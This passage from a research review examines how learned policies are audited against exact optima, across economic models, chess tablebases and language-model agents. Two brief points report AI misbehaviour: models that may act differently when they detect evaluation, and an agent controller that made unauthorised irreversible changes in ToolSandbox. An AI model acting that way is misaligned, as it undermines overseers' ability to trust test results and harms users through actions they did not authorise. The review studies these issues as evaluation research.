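| Certainty-equivalent loss | 0.269% | 0.167% | 0.127% | 0.127% |
| Average error in the share of cash consumed | 0.055 | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Average error in the risky share | 0.069 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.047 |
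| Average one-step improvement gap, visited states | 0.202% | 0.569% | 0.0042% | 0.0045% |
| Average gap, whole grid | 2.89% | 2.38% | 0.544% | 0.544% |
| Largest gap | 412% | 608% | 122% | 117% |
| Grid cells where consumption falls as cash rises | 32 | 34 | 109 | 0 |

All four designs do well on value loss, compared with a loss of 12.7 per cent for a household that consumed all its cash every period. Like value loss, the gaps in the table are percentages of consumption. Each gap is the rise in current and later consumption that would be worth as much as changing one decision. The reference solution's gaps, measured the same way, averaged 0.0002 per cent over visited states and never exceeded 0.10 per cent, so measurement error does not explain the networks' much larger gaps.

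A gap of 412 per cent is possible because the household is very averse to low consumption. Suppose somebody with the same utility function, −c⁻⁴/4, has 2 units to spend over two years, earns no interest and does not discount the future. Spending 0.2 this year and 1.8 next year, instead of 1 in each, lowers their utility as much as dividing consumption in both years by 4.2. Correcting this year's spending is therefore worth as much as a 320 per cent rise in consumption in both years.

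The single network's average gap is 14 times as large over the whole grid as over the visited states. This fits the rare-visits explanation, since the network trained only on lives that its own policy produced. The gap is harder to explain this way for the networks for individual dates. Their average gap is 130 times as large over the grid as over visited states, even though their training samples covered the whole range of cash, including levels that households rarely reach.

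The training objective gives little weight to rich households, which could explain these remaining errors. A household that consumes 5 contributes only 1/625 as much to the objective as one that consumes 1, so a percentage error in a rich household's spending barely affects the score. But the published averages do not show whether the errors occur at high wealth, and confirming this would require a breakdown by cash level.

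The timing of the single network's errors also suggests that they occur where the training objective gives utility little weight. On average, the network's choices match the reference during working life, but late in retirement it saves too much and holds too much of the risky asset. The objective multiplies each period's utility by a weight that shrinks with discounting and, during working life, with the fourth power of income growth. If permanent income doubles over a career, the final period's weight is about half a per cent of the first period's.

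If the network had blurred the change of regime, the errors should have appeared on both sides of the retirement date. Using two networks removed about 40 per cent of the value loss, but it also gave retirement its own training objective and a wider range of starting cash, and the average gap over visited states rose. The late-retirement errors disappeared only when each date had its own network. In that design, Viard and colleagues also rescaled every update to the same size before applying the learning rate, so that late decisions were not trained more weakly than early ones. The low-weight explanation predicts that this would remove the errors, but the design changed several other things at once.

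Consumption falls as cash rises in 109 cells, about 3 per cent of the grid. In the worst of them, it falls by 34 cents for each extra dollar. Economic theory rules this out, yet removing all 109 cases with the shape penalty did not measurably change the value loss. The objective is nearly flat around the best level of consumption, so a rule that stays close to that level can have the wrong slope and still lose almost nothing.

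The average gap over the whole grid can also fall while the value loss rises. When Viard and colleagues retrained the networks for individual dates on 100 simulated base paths per date instead of 200,000, the average gap fell from 0.54 to 0.39 per cent, but the value loss rose from 0.13 to about 1 per cent. An auditor who used the grid average to choose between the two versions would have picked the much worse one.

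The study cannot show whether errors concentrate at switching boundaries between discrete options, because both choices are continuous and the retirement date is fixed. Viard and colleagues also trained each design only once, and another run might rank the designs differently. They do not report errors by distance from the borrowing limit, which would be the natural test of the constraint explanation.

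### Work, unemployment and retirement in Finland

Unlike this study, an older one, *Deep reinforced learning enables solving rich discrete-choice life cycle models* (Tanskanen, 2020), includes discrete choices. It simulated people in Finland from age 18 to 70, who choose each year between work and unemployment, and later also retirement. They cannot save, so they consume their net income. Because working reduces their free time, a net monthly income of 1,800 euros from a full-time job is worth as much to them as 850 euros in benefits.

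The state has six variables: age, employment state, time in that state, current wage, previous wage and accrued pension. Dynamic programming used a grid of 6.45 million points and took about 4.5 hours. Tanskanen compared the dynamic programming solution with ACKTR, which adjusts the policy directly, as A2C does, but scales its updates using an estimate of how strongly they would change the policy. ACKTR took about 1.5 hours to train.

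Expected utility at age 18 was 11.775 under dynamic programming, 11.774 under the network and 11.687 under random choices. The network's loss relative to dynamic programming was equivalent to 0.081 per cent of consumption, compared with 7.39 per cent for random choices, so the network eliminated about 99 per cent of the loss from choosing randomly.

This result is weak evidence about decisions late in life. The discount factor is 0.92 a year, so a payoff at age 60 counts for only 3 per cent as much as one at 18. If the network chose perfectly until 60, its policy could have reduced people's consumption by the equivalent of 4 to 5 per cent in every year of their sixties and still produced a total loss of 0.081 per cent.

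Tanskanen therefore also compared the two policies state by state, using maps of the best action at each combination of wage and pension. The maps cover ages 30, 40, 55, 60, 62 and 64, with separate maps for employed and unemployed people.

| Current state | Where the two policies agree | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | Almost everywhere until retirement age | At 64, on the boundary between working and retiring |
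| Unemployed | At 30 and 40, apart from small differences | From 55, on the boundary between staying unemployed and taking work; at the lowest retirement age, on the boundary between work and retirement |

This is direct evidence that disagreement occurs at switching boundaries. The boundary may not be the only cause, because unemployed people choose between work and benefits at every age but the clear differences begin only at 55. The decision may be harder from then on, since the best choice depends on benefit rules and an approaching retirement date. Decisions this late also matter less for utility measured at age 18. They may not have had less weight in training, though, because many programs of this kind weight all sampled decisions equally, whatever the person's age.

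The maps are some evidence that rarely visited states are not the main cause of disagreement. The wages and pensions in the simulated lives were tightly clustered, so the network had to extrapolate over most of each map, and at younger ages it did so almost perfectly. Extrapolating a discrete choice is easy when the same action is best throughout a large region, but it would be harder to extrapolate a consumption level that has to change with every state. However, Tanskanen compared the maps by eye and did not count the wrong cells or measure their distance from the boundary.

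The largest visible difference is in the employment rate near retirement age. One year of work entitles a person to a year of earnings-related unemployment benefit, so under dynamic programming many people alternate between the two. Because they do so at the same ages, the employment rate has sharp spikes, which are missing from the network's results. Part of the smoothness could come from Tanskanen's averaging of ten separately trained networks. If each had spikes at slightly different ages, the average would hide them.

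Small differences in policy can matter more when economists use the model to evaluate a reform. The following figures are in person-years of employment.

| Quantity | Dynamic programming | Network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment before any reform | 2,083,615 | 2,075,449 | 0.4% |
| Effect of raising the retirement age from 63.5 to 66 | +104,959 | +94,484 | 10% |
| Effect of a basic income of 500 euros a month, with a 40% flat tax | −483,459 | −454,817 | 6% |

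For each reform, both methods estimate employment effects in the same direction and of similar size, but the percentage errors are much larger for these effects than for the level of employment. A reform changes employment by moving people across boundaries, so an error in a boundary's position can directly affect the estimate. The difference for the retirement age may be due to chance, because the network's employment figures had a standard deviation of 17,785 across training runs, which leaves even a ten-run average uncertain by several thousand.

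The dynamic programming solution also needed checking, because the network often scored better than it during development. Tanskanen traced such cases to parts of the model that were implemented incorrectly in the dynamic programming code, such as a transition between states.

### A larger Finnish model without a reference

*A rich life cycle model of labor supply in Finland* (Tanskanen, 2025) applies the same algorithm to a much larger problem. The model has 67 state variables and 16 employment states, and it follows two adults who may form a couple and have children. Every three months they decide whether to work, for how many hours and when to retire. Dynamic programming cannot provide a reference solution, because even an earlier version with 13 variables would have needed a grid of about 10²¹ states.

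Tanskanen writes that it is "not fully clear" how close the policy is to the global optimum. The reasons to trust the policy are the comparison in the small model, theoretical results about similar algorithms, and repeated training. The small model is relevant, but it had only three employment states, and the differences appeared where benefit rules and retirement interact. The large model has many more such rules.

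Repeated training cannot rule out an error shared by every run. Tanskanen used 50 repetitions to estimate that a Finnish government programme of benefit cuts and tax changes would raise employment by 57,865 full-time equivalents. The standard deviation of total employment across repetitions was about 4,000 to 5,000, so the estimated effect is clearly distinguishable from training noise. But every repetition continued from a previously fitted network. If that network had learned to put a decision boundary in the wrong place, all 50 could have inherited the error.

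The model reproduces Finnish employment rates well, but this is also weak evidence that the policy is optimal, because Tanskanen chose the values people place on free time to match those rates. If the network made people retire too early, a lower value of free time could offset the error, and the employment rate would still match the data. The error might then reappear when a reform changed the incentive to retire.

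### Inventories, queues and options

Pokou (2026), in *Low-Complexity Policy Tessellations in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, measured how often learned policies differ from the optimal ones in 11 small operations problems with exact solutions. In seven of them a firm decides how much stock to order, and in four it decides whether to admit an arrival to a queue. Pokou trained some methods on the optimal actions, computed by dynamic programming, and others on rewards. The table gives the share of states in which each method chose a wrong action, averaged over 15 random seeds.

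| Method | Trained on | Inventory problems | Queue problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that gives extra weight to close decisions | Optimal actions | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| Majority vote of the nearest sampled states, closer ones counting more | Optimal actions | 1.0% | about 0 |
| Fitted Q iteration with decision trees | Rewards | 21% | 12–13% |
| Tabular Q-learning | Rewards | 61% | 12–13% |

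The first row shows that a network can represent these boundaries very accurately when trained on the correct answers. The higher error rates therefore come at least partly from learning through rewards, not simply from the existence of a boundary. The comparison does not include DQN or PPO, so it provides little evidence about how well deep reinforcement learning would do. An error rate of 61 per cent also does not necessarily imply a large loss.

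Pokou argues that errors far from a boundary cause large losses but are easy to avoid, while errors near it are more frequent but cause smaller ones. The accompanying theorem bounds the loss of a policy that errs only where the two best actions are close in value. Because the theorem assumes that errors occur only there, it is not evidence that they do.

*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026), a later paper by the same author, reconstructs an optimal policy by querying its actions in selected states. The reconstruction disagrees with the optimal policy only in a narrow band around the estimated boundaries, as expected from this method. If a policy has a single threshold among 1,000 states, ten well-chosen queries are enough to find it, and stopping early leaves uncertainty only in the interval that contains the threshold. There is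 no such guarantee that the errors of a network trained by trial and error will stay near the boundaries.

Tables can also learn a smooth problem almost perfectly. Rawat trained Q-learning tables on a consumption and savings problem with ten random seeds. The ordinary version differed from the dynamic programming solution at no more than one wealth level, and two versions designed to be cautious about possible income losses matched their reference solutions exactly. A table stores each state separately, so it cannot blur neighbouring states together as a network can.

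For stopping problems, comparisons of a learned policy's value with a benchmark are easier to find than comparisons of its decisions. Bo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Time Optimal Stopping*, trained a network to decide when to exercise an American put option, which gives its holder the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. The network estimates how much better exercising now would be than waiting, and the learned rule exercises the option when this estimate is positive. For starting prices between 70 and 130 and an exercise price of 100, the rule's value closely matched a numerical benchmark. Bo and colleagues did not compare the exercise boundaries.

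There is even less evidence for default and adjustment costs. Önder's default study compared numerical methods with one another, not with a trained network. In the durable-goods model, Druedahl and colleagues found that nearly all households chose the same option under both policies, but they reported this share by age, not by distance from the boundary.

### Disagreement at boundaries, losses elsewhere

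For discrete choices, the evidence moderately supports the claim that disagreement concentrates near switching boundaries. Tanskanen's maps are the best evidence from a network trained by trial and error, but they come from one model and include no count of errors. They also cannot separate the effect of the boundary from the effects of age and complicated benefit rules.

The evidence does not support the same claim about value loss. None of these studies divides the loss between states near a boundary and states far from it, and some of the mistakes that lose the most value in solved problems are clearly far from one. The policy from QuantEcon's Q-learning table accepted a wage far below the optimal cut-off, and the networks that Zeng and colleagues flagged for failing to trade had large average action gaps.

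Rare visits and low weight are the best-supported explanations for the errors. The portfolio study found far larger one-step gaps in states that households seldom reach, and the single network's choices drifted from the reference in late retirement. Both findings concern continuous choices, and the study cannot fully separate the two explanations. The evidence that the regime change at retirement causes errors is weaker, because the visible errors came long after retirement and splitting the network at that date also changed other parts of the training.

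The constraint explanation is untested because none of these studies reports errors by distance from a limit. A proper test of a borrowing limit's effect on errors would have to vary the limit while keeping the training samples around it equally dense.

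## Large models tested on problems with a known optimum

In most of the economic studies, each network learned a single problem. Large language models and chess engines learn much broader tasks, for which nobody can compute the optimal policy. An auditor can still test such a model, or the method used to train it, on a small problem with a known answer.

### Learning from preferences in a job search

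Developers often train language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they fit a reward model to these judgements, then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and makes the preferred answers more likely. Rawat compared both approaches with the exact optimum in the 112-state job-search problem.

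Each job has a wage between $20,000 and $125,000 and an amenity score from 0 to 6 for things like the commute and job security. Well-paid jobs tend to have low amenity scores. The worker's utility from a job is 0.6 times the logarithm of the wage (in thousands) plus 0.4 times the amenity score. Each comparison is between 15-period careers of a worker who makes every choice at random. The better career is more likely to be labelled as preferred when the difference in utility is larger.

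Two of the methods infer the payoffs from the labels and then use value iteration. One is given the form of the utility function and estimates only the weight on wages. It reached 99.9 per cent of the optimal value with 25 comparisons. In the run that Rawat examined state by state, with 5,000 comparisons, it estimated the weight as 0.597 and its policy was optimal in every state. The other uses a neural network as its reward model and needed 5,000 comparisons to reach the same value. DPO stopped improving after 500 comparisons, at about 95 per cent of the optimal value. With 5,000, it agreed with the optimal policy in 57 per cent of states, compared with 96 per cent for the neural network method.

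Rawat attributes this plateau to states that the random careers rarely visit. DPO stores a separate number for each state and can adjust it only when a recorded career passes through that state. Value iteration can still evaluate rarely visited states because it combines the estimated payoff of a rarely seen job with the known transition probabilities. Jobs with high amenity scores were under-represented in the random careers, and DPO's worker accepted jobs with an average score of 3.4, compared with 4.8 under the optimal policy.

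Poor coverage may be only part of the explanation. The 5,000 comparisons contain 150,000 periods, an average of more than 1,300 per state, so even fairly rare states should have appeared many times. Incumbent continuation could also produce a plateau, because random choices follow every decision in the recorded careers. The labels therefore reflect the value of accepting a job that the worker will probably quit within a period or two. Somebody who expects to quit that soon has little reason to hold out for a better job, which would also explain why DPO accepted worse ones. Breaking down the disagreement by number of visits would help to separate the two explanations, but Rawat does not do this.

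The simulation only loosely resembles how developers train language models. Developers cannot run value iteration over every possible answer, so RLHF typically uses PPO instead, which is not guaranteed to find the best policy. A language model can also generalise from one situation to another, which DPO's table of separate numbers could not do here. The result is better evidence about the limits of learning from a fixed set of comparisons than about which method trains better language models.

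### Language models choosing actions

*Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) tested a language model on a problem with a known optimal solution. The problem simulated a coding agent in an environment with 46 reachable states and some hidden variables. The model received a one-page description and chose an action in each state. In a separate test, the model only estimated the probabilities of each action's outcomes, and dynamic programming determined the actions.

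| How the actions were chosen | Expected minutes per task |
|---|---|
| A controller that knows the hidden variables | 18.82 |
| QMDP, which tracks a belief about the hidden variables | 27.9 |
| Dynamic programming on the visible state, true probabilities | 29.94 |
| Dynamic programming on the visible state, the model's estimates | 29.94 |
| The model, after reasoning about each choice | 32.21 |
| The model, with a quick judgement | 32.96 |

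The fair reference for the model's choices is 29.94, because that solution also uses only the visible state. The model's tasks took 8 per cent longer than this with reasoning and 10 per cent longer without it, and its choices matched the reference in 59 and 54 per cent of states respectively. Decisions based on the model's probability estimates were as good as those based on the true probabilities, so the model apparently had enough information about the environment but combined it poorly.

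Vatsa and Eiers point out some limits. Claude models played every role. Claude Opus 5.5 made the quick judgements and the estimates, but an older model, Claude Opus 5, made the reasoned choices. Claude also wrote the simulated world, including its probabilities, so those probabilities may have been unusually easy for another Claude model to estimate. The results do not show which states the model chose badly in.

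Bandit problems test whether a model will give up reward now to learn something useful. Suppose a player has ten rounds and two slot machines. Machine A pays $6 every time. Machine B either pays $10 every time or never pays, with equal chance. B's average is only $5, so a greedy player sticks with A and earns $60. A player who tries B once and then sticks with the better machine earns $100 if B pays and $54 if it doesn't, or $77 on average. Researchers usually report *regret*, the shortfall from always playing the better machine, which would earn $80 on average. The greedy player's regret is $20, but even the best possible player has a regret of $3, because no player can know at the start which machine is better.

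According to *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models often play greedily in such problems. After reinforcement learning on bandits, they performed about as well as the standard methods UCB, which gives a bonus to options it has tried less often, and Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability that it is the best. Models trained to imitate UCB often earned more than UCB itself, but they could abandon an option too early after a few bad results. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates the regret from failing to find a good option from the regret from finding one and not using it. It does this by computing the most an agent could have earned from what it had already discovered. These studies are more than a year old, so current models may explore better.

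*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found that language models combined with conventional ordering algorithms did better than either alone. On that paper's benchmark, Vatsa and Eiers later beat every published method with a solved policy that used no language model. Their policy relies on estimates of demand and delivery times, so its score is not an exact optimum either.

### Saving advice over a lifetime

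*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), a study of household finance, best shows where a language model's decisions go wrong. The researchers asked 1,000 US adults to write prompts seeking advice on spending and investing. They then simulated people who follow GPT-5.2's advice every year of their lives, with random incomes, job losses and investment returns. A second language model converted the written advice into amounts.

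An optimal plan depends on how patient and risk-averse a person is, and the prompts rarely make this clear. Choukhmane and colleagues therefore looked for the preferences under which the advice came closest to optimal in a life-cycle model. The best fit required an annual discount factor of 1.034, which means valuing next year's consumption more than this year's. The factor was 1.054 for Gemini 3 Flash and was 1.032 for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

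Even with these preferences, GPT-5.2's advice differed from the model's solution in particular situations:

- After a job loss, income fell by about half, and so did recommended consumption. In the solution, consumption barely falls because people draw on their savings.
- In retirement, more than 98 per cent of recommended withdrawals were at most 4 per cent of assets, a common rule of thumb. Almost nobody in the solution withdraws so little.
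- When returns changed the share of stocks in a portfolio, the advice mostly left the new share in place, while people in the solution rebalance.

Some of these differences may not be mistakes. For example, a wish to leave an inheritance, which the model omits, could justify small withdrawals. Cutting consumption in half after a job loss is harder to justify when savings can cover the gap.

### Chess endgames

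Chess is unsolved, but computers have solved every endgame with up to seven pieces by working backwards from the final positions. The resulting *tablebases* list the best moves and the outcome under perfect play. An auditor can therefore test a chess engine on part of its actual task instead of a separate toy problem.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, did this for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns by playing against itself. They tested a weak network from early in training and a strong one from much later on every non-trivial endgame with three or four pieces. A move counted as a mistake only if it changed the outcome under perfect play, such as from a win to a draw, so winning more slowly than necessary did not count. Their published counts give the following error rates over 20.6 million four-piece positions.

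| Network | Without search | With a search of 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With search, the strong version made 714 mistakes, about one in every 29,000 positions. It made none in the three-piece endgames.

Haque and colleagues also sorted positions by the number of moves to checkmate or, for a draw, by the length of the longest loss that a wrong move could lead to. Without search, the strong network made more mistakes at distances that few positions have. This fits the rare-visits explanation, although Haque and colleagues counted positions in the tablebase, not in the network's training games. With search, the remaining mistakes were all in positions far from checkmate, where 400 simulations may not reach the end of the game.

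*Impartial Games* (2022) offers a different explanation. It found that Leela often misevaluates positions where the result depends on whose turn it is, including those in which a player would prefer not to move. If that is the main problem, more training on rare positions may not be enough.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023), a follow-up study, added five-piece endgames and a second engine. Without search, Stockfish chose a wrong move in 1.47 per cent of winning positions and Leela in 1.32 per cent. When White had a queen and a rook against a single pawn, the pawn was under attack in 87 per cent of the positions Stockfish got wrong, but in only 57.5 per cent of those it played correctly. In most of the other endgames, an attacked pawn made mistakes less likely.

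Test results also depend on the choice of opponent. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) tested game-playing networks that AI models had written directly, without training them on games. With a king and rook against a king, one network could force checkmate from 61.8 per cent of positions against a single optimal defender, but from only 8.7 per cent against every possible defence. An optimal defender delays checkmate for as long as possible, but a different defence can lead the network into positions that it handles badly.

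### What a solved problem reveals about an unsolved one

A large model may do well on a solved problem only because it learned the answer in training. Rust's bus engine problem and many inventory problems are in textbooks, so a model may have learned the formula even if the prompt leaves it out. In an extreme case, one of the AI-written chess networks had the tablebase's distances to checkmate built in, and it forced checkmate from every position with a king and rook against a king. That result is not evidence about larger endgames, because the table has to grow with the number of positions.

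Auditors can make recall less useful by changing the story and the numbers. In the six-state engine problem, the best cut-off is mileage 2 when a replacement costs 2, mileage 4 when it costs 6, and mileage 5 when it costs 10. A model that has memorised one of these answers will fail on the other versions. A model that can run code may write a short program to solve each version, so the auditor has to decide whether to allow this. If the model will have no such program for its real task, a test that allows one measures the wrong skill. If a model chooses badly in a problem it could have memorised, the result still counts against it, because recall cannot explain failure.

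Another difficulty is that a language model's choices depend on the wording of the prompt as well as the state. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that models often settled early on a worse option in bandit problems unless the prompt told them to explore. In the study of financial advice, men were advised to hold more in diversified stock funds than women were. About two-thirds of the difference came from what men and women wrote, but the rest remained when the prompts differed only in a label such as "I am a man". Repeating the same prompt also changed the recommended annual consumption, with a median standard deviation of $3,220. An optimal policy for the stated problem would not change with an irrelevant label or from one repetition to the next.

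The best approach is to treat the prompt's wording as part of the state and test many versions, preferably ones that real users wrote. Choukhmane and colleagues did this and also wrote a structured prompt listing every relevant fact about the person. With that prompt, the implied discount factor fell from 1.034 to 0.990 and consumption dropped less after a job loss, but the model still failed to rebalance portfolios. Poor wording or missing information therefore probably explains part of the consumption problem, but not the failure to rebalance.

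It is hard to know whether a result will hold in a larger problem. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) used AlphaZero's method, which combines self-play with search, to train networks on Chomp, a game in which players take turns removing squares from a board and the one who takes the corner square loses. On 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards, the program made the right move on every turn from a winning position in the recorded games. On a 9 × 10 board, it matched the exact solution on only 61 per cent of moves and its first move was always wrong, a failure that an audit of square boards alone would have missed. Size cannot explain the failure, since 9 × 10 lies between the two boards on which the program succeeded. Square boards have a simple winning strategy: leave only one row and one column of equal length, then mirror the opponent. No such shortcut is known for rectangular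 boards in general.

Kong and colleagues also trained a version that received the correct moves for some positions. On a 10 × 11 board, it played all 60 test games perfectly but chose the wrong move in 6 of 35 randomly generated positions. Perfect play from the usual starting point therefore did not guarantee correct moves from other positions in the same game.

A result from solved problems can be checked on larger ones with a weaker measure, such as playing strength. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) trained networks with a simple version of value iteration that looks one move ahead. On Connect Four, Hex and artificial games with known solutions, these networks estimated position values more accurately than AlphaZero's did. The researchers then tested Othello and 9 × 9 Go, which had no practical exact solution.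 An existing AlphaZero-style program played better with their value networks and the same search budget. This is preliminary evidence that the advantage found on solved games extends to larger ones, but it cannot show how far either program is from perfect play.

Some large tasks also contain a small decision problem. Vatsa and Eiers studied a benchmark in which an AI agent helps customers repair their phone service. The agent's messages varied endlessly, but 1,721 conversations contained only 69 distinct decision states, as they defined them. Only 2 of 965 later test conversations reached a new one. In about 98 per cent of Claude Opus 5.5's turns, the state was enough to determine the content of a suitable message or action. For an agent fixing bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library, this was true of only 15 to 22 per cent of turns, because most of the work was writing code. A solved decision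 problem can therefore cover most of the phone-support task but little of the programming task. (Language models played the customers, and real ones may be less predictable.)

Even when a task reduces to a small problem, the quality of the solution depends on the estimated probabilities. Vatsa and Eiers also computed policies for deciding what to do when an automated software test fails: run it again, ignore the failure, undo the change or ask a person. In simulations of 1,173 failures, these policies had lower costs than simple rules. On the 169 failures for which every rerun had actually happened, the policy they chose to report was not clearly better than rerunning the test once and then asking a person. Another of their policies had the lowest cost of all in a simulator built on the same assumptions about how often tests fail by chance, but the highest cost of the four planned policies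 on the real outcomes.

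## Judging large AI agents when no optimum can be computed

The phone-support agent that Vatsa and Eiers studied was unusual because 69 decision states covered nearly all of its conversations. Nobody can list the states for an agent that writes software or works on the open web, let alone find the best action in each. Developers and outside evaluators therefore judge such agents using substitutes for the reference solution.

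### What the audit requires

An audit against an exact solution needs five things, and a large agent lacks most of them.

| Requirement | Six-state engine problem | Agent fixing software in a test environment | Agent working on the open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined state | Mileage | Files, running programs and the conversation so far, which the auditor can save but not list in full | Includes other people's servers and intentions, which nobody can save |
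| A known transition law | Yes | No formula, but the auditor can run the environment and see what happens | No, and the auditor often cannot repeat an event |
| An agreed objective | Discounted cost | Usually a proxy, such as passing a set of tests | What the user wanted, which users rarely state in full |
| A computable optimum | Yes | Only for small parts of the task | No |
| A way to query the policy in any state | Yes, with six queries | From any state that the auditor can save or build | Only in imitations of real situations |

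The optimum cannot be computed even in a simple test environment. An agent that picks one of 10 commands at each of 50 steps has 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, and real agents have even more because they write their commands as free text.

An auditor can query a language model by showing it any transcript and recording what it does next, but the model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's Claude models, lists among its limitations that this "evaluation awareness" may be more common than the company believes. The networks in the engine and retirement problems do not have this difficulty, because they respond to a given state the same way in an audit as in use.

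### The best human as the reference

The simplest substitute for an optimal policy is the best solution anyone has produced. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design experiments by comparing them with human experts. Its eight tasks are small AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs the experiments on one graphics processor for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best attempt at each became the reference.

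The main measure is how efficiently a model uses the processor. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

This works like the value loss, but with an expert in place of the optimal policy. It can show which of two policies is better, but not how far either is from the best possible one. As with the durable-goods grid, a score above the reference proves only that the reference was not optimal. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks where the best achievable score is far better than what experts reach, so that the test would stay useful as models improved. The reference also depends on how many experts tried the task. The average here was three, and after three attempts, a fourth equally skilled expert would have a one in four chance of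 beating them all.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the unit. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, but their final scores, regardless of processor time, have doubled only every 14.6 months. The multiplier is more useful to a laboratory that wants the same results sooner, and the final score is more useful to one that wants better results.

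Jaffe and Sherburn also made the objective unclear on four tasks by withholding the scoring rule and the validation data. The multipliers of two older models fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and from 0.14 to 0.057, but with so few tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts never attempted the unclear versions, so these multipliers probably understate how well the models would compare with experts on them.

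An overall score also does not show which decisions were bad. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different random seed. A state-by-state audit would look for this kind of fault, but here someone had to find it by reading the transcripts, and nobody knows how much it lowered the score.

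A limit on performance could be estimated for one part of the work, in which models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments. Repeating 24 experiments nine times each showed how much of the outcome was random. Models have closed about half the gap between the error of a naive forecast, which repeats the last score, and the error that this randomness makes unavoidable. That percentage is more informative than a multiplier because both ends of its scale are fixed.

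When nobody can measure the outcome, expert opinion may have to serve as the reference. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research. The test has 92 pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with its answers 77 per cent of the time, while Claude Fable 5's answers matched 60 per cent of the time. If a model scored well above 77 per cent, it would be hard to tell whether it had good judgement or had learned the habits of that panel. The test probably leaves out close decisions, because it includes only judgements that researchers were highly confident in.

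### Restarting from a saved point

An auditor who can copy an agent's environment can measure the effect of a single decision directly. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agents' Last Doubt* using ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which an agent uses software tools to help a user. They saved the environment at 1,036 decision points and made a copy of each for every available kind of action: asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. In each copy, they forced the agent to take the assigned kind of action for one turn, then let it continue as usual. They recorded whether it completed the task, how much interaction this took and whether it made an irreversible change without authorisation.

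The 3,115 outcomes are analogous to the one-step improvement gap, with the agent as the incumbent policy that resumes control. Like the single changes in the engine problem, they therefore don't show what a complete change of policy would do. Liu and colleagues trained a controller to choose actions using these outcomes. When the controller stayed in charge throughout, it overrode 93 per cent of decisions and the agent's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.071. They then made the controller permanently return control to the agent after choosing the same kind of action several times in a row. The table shows how the result varied with the number of repeats required.

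| Repeats before handing back | Decisions overridden, development tasks | Change in score | Decisions overridden, new tasks | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | +0.038 | 10% | +0.036 |
| 3 | 19% | +0.036 | 20% | +0.023 |
| 4 | 31% | +0.035 | 32% | +0.004 |
| 5 | 44% | +0.012 | 42% | −0.007 |

The gains shrink as overrides become more frequent. We would expect this if the recorded outcomes become misleading once the agent no longer makes the later decisions, but the controller may also simply have chosen badly. Liu and colleagues could not establish that the controller did better than a fixed schedule of actions with a similar number of overrides. It also led to more unauthorised irreversible changes than the agent made alone, even in versions that raised the score.

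Chance can also change which action appears best. Liu and colleagues ran each action only once, and when they compared three repetitions of the procedure, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. Single runs exaggerate the gaps between actions too. If three actions each succeed half the time, their outcomes will still differ in three-quarters of cases, and the best outcome will exceed that of the agent's own choice by 0.375 on average. An auditor would need roughly 800 runs of each action to distinguish a 55 per cent success rate from a 50 per cent one with reasonable confidence.

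The method also requires an environment that the auditor can copy, and a live website or a customer who has already read an email can't be returned to an earlier state. A weaker version of the test uses records of past attempts. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, searched agents' records for points where two attempts at the same task took different directions and had different results, or where an agent abandoned one direction for another that worked. They showed a model the record up to that point and asked it twice to pick the better direction, reversing the order of the options the second time. Guessing gets both answers right 25 per cent of the time, and the best of 14 models scored 59.7 per cent. The average over all models was 62.3 per cent when the decisive evidence was already in the record, but 21.0 per cent when it appeared only after substantial further work.

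These questions resemble a measure of policy disagreement, so they do not show how much worse the result of a wrong choice would be. The answers also come from hindsight, and the direction that worked was not necessarily the one more likely to work. If one direction succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, and someone tries each once, the worse direction accounts for 30 per cent of the cases in which only one succeeds. Pan and colleagues dropped questions whose recorded outcome did not clearly support the answer, which should remove some of these cases. Two reviewers agreed with the answers in 170 of 172 clear judgements, but this is weak evidence that the answers are right, since the reviewers had also seen the outcomes.

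An alternative is to hide the outcome from the judge. In *DENSE* (2026), a language model scores each step of an agent's work using only the information the agent had at the time. This avoids unfairly comparing the policy with a reference that had more information, but it replaces an observed result with another model's assessment.

### Planted faults

Researchers can also plant a fault, so that they know the right answer, and check whether the audit finds it. Zeng and colleagues did this with their three faulty trading rules. The result is the share of planted faults that the audit catches, which measures the audit rather than the agent.

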